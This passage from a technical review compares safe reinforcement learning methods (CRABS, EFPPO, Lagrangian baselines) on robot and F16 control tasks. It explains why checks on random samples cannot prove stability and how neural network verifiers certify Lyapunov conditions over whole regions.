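CRABS was tested on four tasks with two to four state variables. In three of them, the best reward lay close to the safety limit. One of these rewarded a cart for moving as far as possible from the centre, but ended the episode if its pole tilted more than 11 degrees.

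CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs per task. SAC, CPO, SQRL and Recovery RL often had hundreds, and had at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the pendulum. These totals exclude violations in the 40,000 recorded steps that SQRL and Recovery RL also received. CRABS earned less reward than SAC on two of the tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-made safe region, the robot had many violations and earned little reward.

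CRABS can predict a failure that is not in its training data, which a safety critic trained only on failures cannot do. But its predictions are only as accurate as its models, and Luo and Ma identify the amount of data needed to learn accurate long-range predictions as the main difficulty in larger systems.

### Stability and safety in one certificate

A robot may need to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. One certificate can require each action to bring the robot closer to the target, and another can require each action to keep the robot clear of walls. If a wall stands between the robot and its target, there may be no action that satisfies both. A control Lyapunov barrier function combines the two requirements in a single certificate.

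MIT researchers So and Fan found such functions hard to train. They compared their own method, EFPPO, which has no certificate, with two controllers based on a joint certificate. On the larger systems, they compared EFPPO with Stooke and colleagues' version of the Lagrangian method.

| System (state variables) | Method | Stayed safe | Reached and held target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a line (2) | Joint certificate, first controller | 96% | 18% |
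| | Joint certificate, second controller | 99% | 4% |
| | EFPPO | 100% | 100% |
| Point on a plane (2) | Joint certificate, either controller | 100% | 0% |
| | EFPPO | 100% | 100% |
| Hopping robot (12) | Lagrangian | 72% | 9% |
| | EFPPO | 83% | 84% |
| F16 in a flight corridor (17) | Lagrangian | 83% | 1% |
| | EFPPO | 82% | 84% |

The first two systems are simple linear ones, so nonlinear dynamics can't explain the failures there. So and Fan give two other reasons. Training a joint certificate requires examples of states from which the robot can stay safe, and that set is usually unknown. The training objective can also be improved by multiplying the certificate by a small number, which shrinks its measured errors without changing what it certifies. In the cubic example, $V=x^2$ rises at a rate of 0.51 at $x=1.1$. For $V=0.01x^2$ the rate is only 0.005, but the system escapes just as fast.

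EFPPO gives the policy a budget $z$ for its total task cost and minimises

$$\max\Big\{\text{worst constraint violation},\;\;\text{total task cost}-z\Big\}$$

The policy concentrates on safety when the budget is large, because the violation is then the bigger term, and on the task when the budget is small. After training, the method uses the smallest budget for which the expression is at most zero in the current state. It doesn't multiply the violation by a penalty weight, so training avoids the ever-growing weights that So and Fan blame for the Lagrangian method's poor results.

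On the F16, the method held the target altitude about 70 times as often as the Lagrangian method at nearly the same safety rate. Some starting states may have been unrecoverable, so 100% may not have been possible. Because the two rates were counted separately, the share of flights that both stayed safe and held the target altitude could be anywhere from 67% to 82%. So and Fan trained and tested the controller in a simulator and did not allow for errors in the model or prove that the controller is stable.

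### What a check on samples proves

Suppose an engineer tests $V=x^2$ for the cubic system at 50 random points between −1.05 and 1.05. The condition fails wherever $|x|$ is above 1, which is about 5% of the range. There is a 9% chance that all 50 points pass, in which case the engineer would certify states from which the system escapes to infinity.

Passing every test on random samples bounds the failure rate only for starts like those tested. If a controller recovers from all 500 random pushes, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.6% of such pushes. This gives no assurance about harder pushes or the worst state in the region. A search for violations, as in CRABS, is more likely than random sampling to find rare failures, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Ruling out violations between the tested points requires a bound on how much the function can change there,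 such as the margin $L\tau$.

With learned policies, the samples usually come from states that the policy visits, so they provide little information about unfamiliar ones. Sampling the whole space becomes inefficient as variables are added. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that the region of attraction fills a vanishingly small share of the space when there are many variables, so random samples nearly always miss it. If the region were a ball that just fitted inside a box, it would fill 79% of the box with two variables, 0.03% with 12, and about one part in 930,000 with 17. The paper therefore guides sampling towards the region's boundary and expands the training area step by step.

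### Proofs that cover whole boxes

A verifier proves that the condition holds everywhere in a region, not only at selected points. For the cubic system, $V$ falls at a rate of $2x^2-2x^4$. Between $x=0.5$ and $x=0.8$, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.82, so the rate is at least −0.32. This bound is too loose to prove the condition. Splitting the interval at 0.65 gives lower bounds of 0.14 and 0.03. Both are positive, so these two calculations prove the condition for every point in the interval.

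Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a program that does this for neural networks, with tighter linear bounds. It splits only the boxes where the result is unclear and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. They argue that older methods scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware, and that some of them work only for polynomials or particular kinds of network.

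One of those older tools is the SMT solver, a program that either finds a state violating a formula or proves that none exists. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) still uses one to verify a Lyapunov function that is the sum of a quadratic function and a neural network. On benchmark systems, the verified regions were much less conservative than those from traditional Lyapunov functions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions. It uses limits on the network's curvature to tighten the bounds. Each box then takes longer to check, but far fewer boxes are needed.

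All these proofs apply to the dynamics given to the verifier. If the real robot is heavier than its model, the proof doesn't cover it unless the proof includes a margin for model error, as Berkenkamp and colleagues' test does.

What a verifier can certify depends on the number of variables, the size of the region, the networks and the tightness of the bounds. Splitting the region can take a lot of computation when there are many variables. Halving a box along each of 17 variables produces 131,072 smaller boxes, and halving those again in the same way produces about 17 billion. The introductory Lyapunov example by Li and colleagues and the pendulum of Berkenkamp and colleagues each have two state variables. Certification is therefore realistic for systems with a few state variables, and better verifiers may raise that number. For the F16, which has 17 variables, So and Fan report success rates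 in simulation but give no proof.
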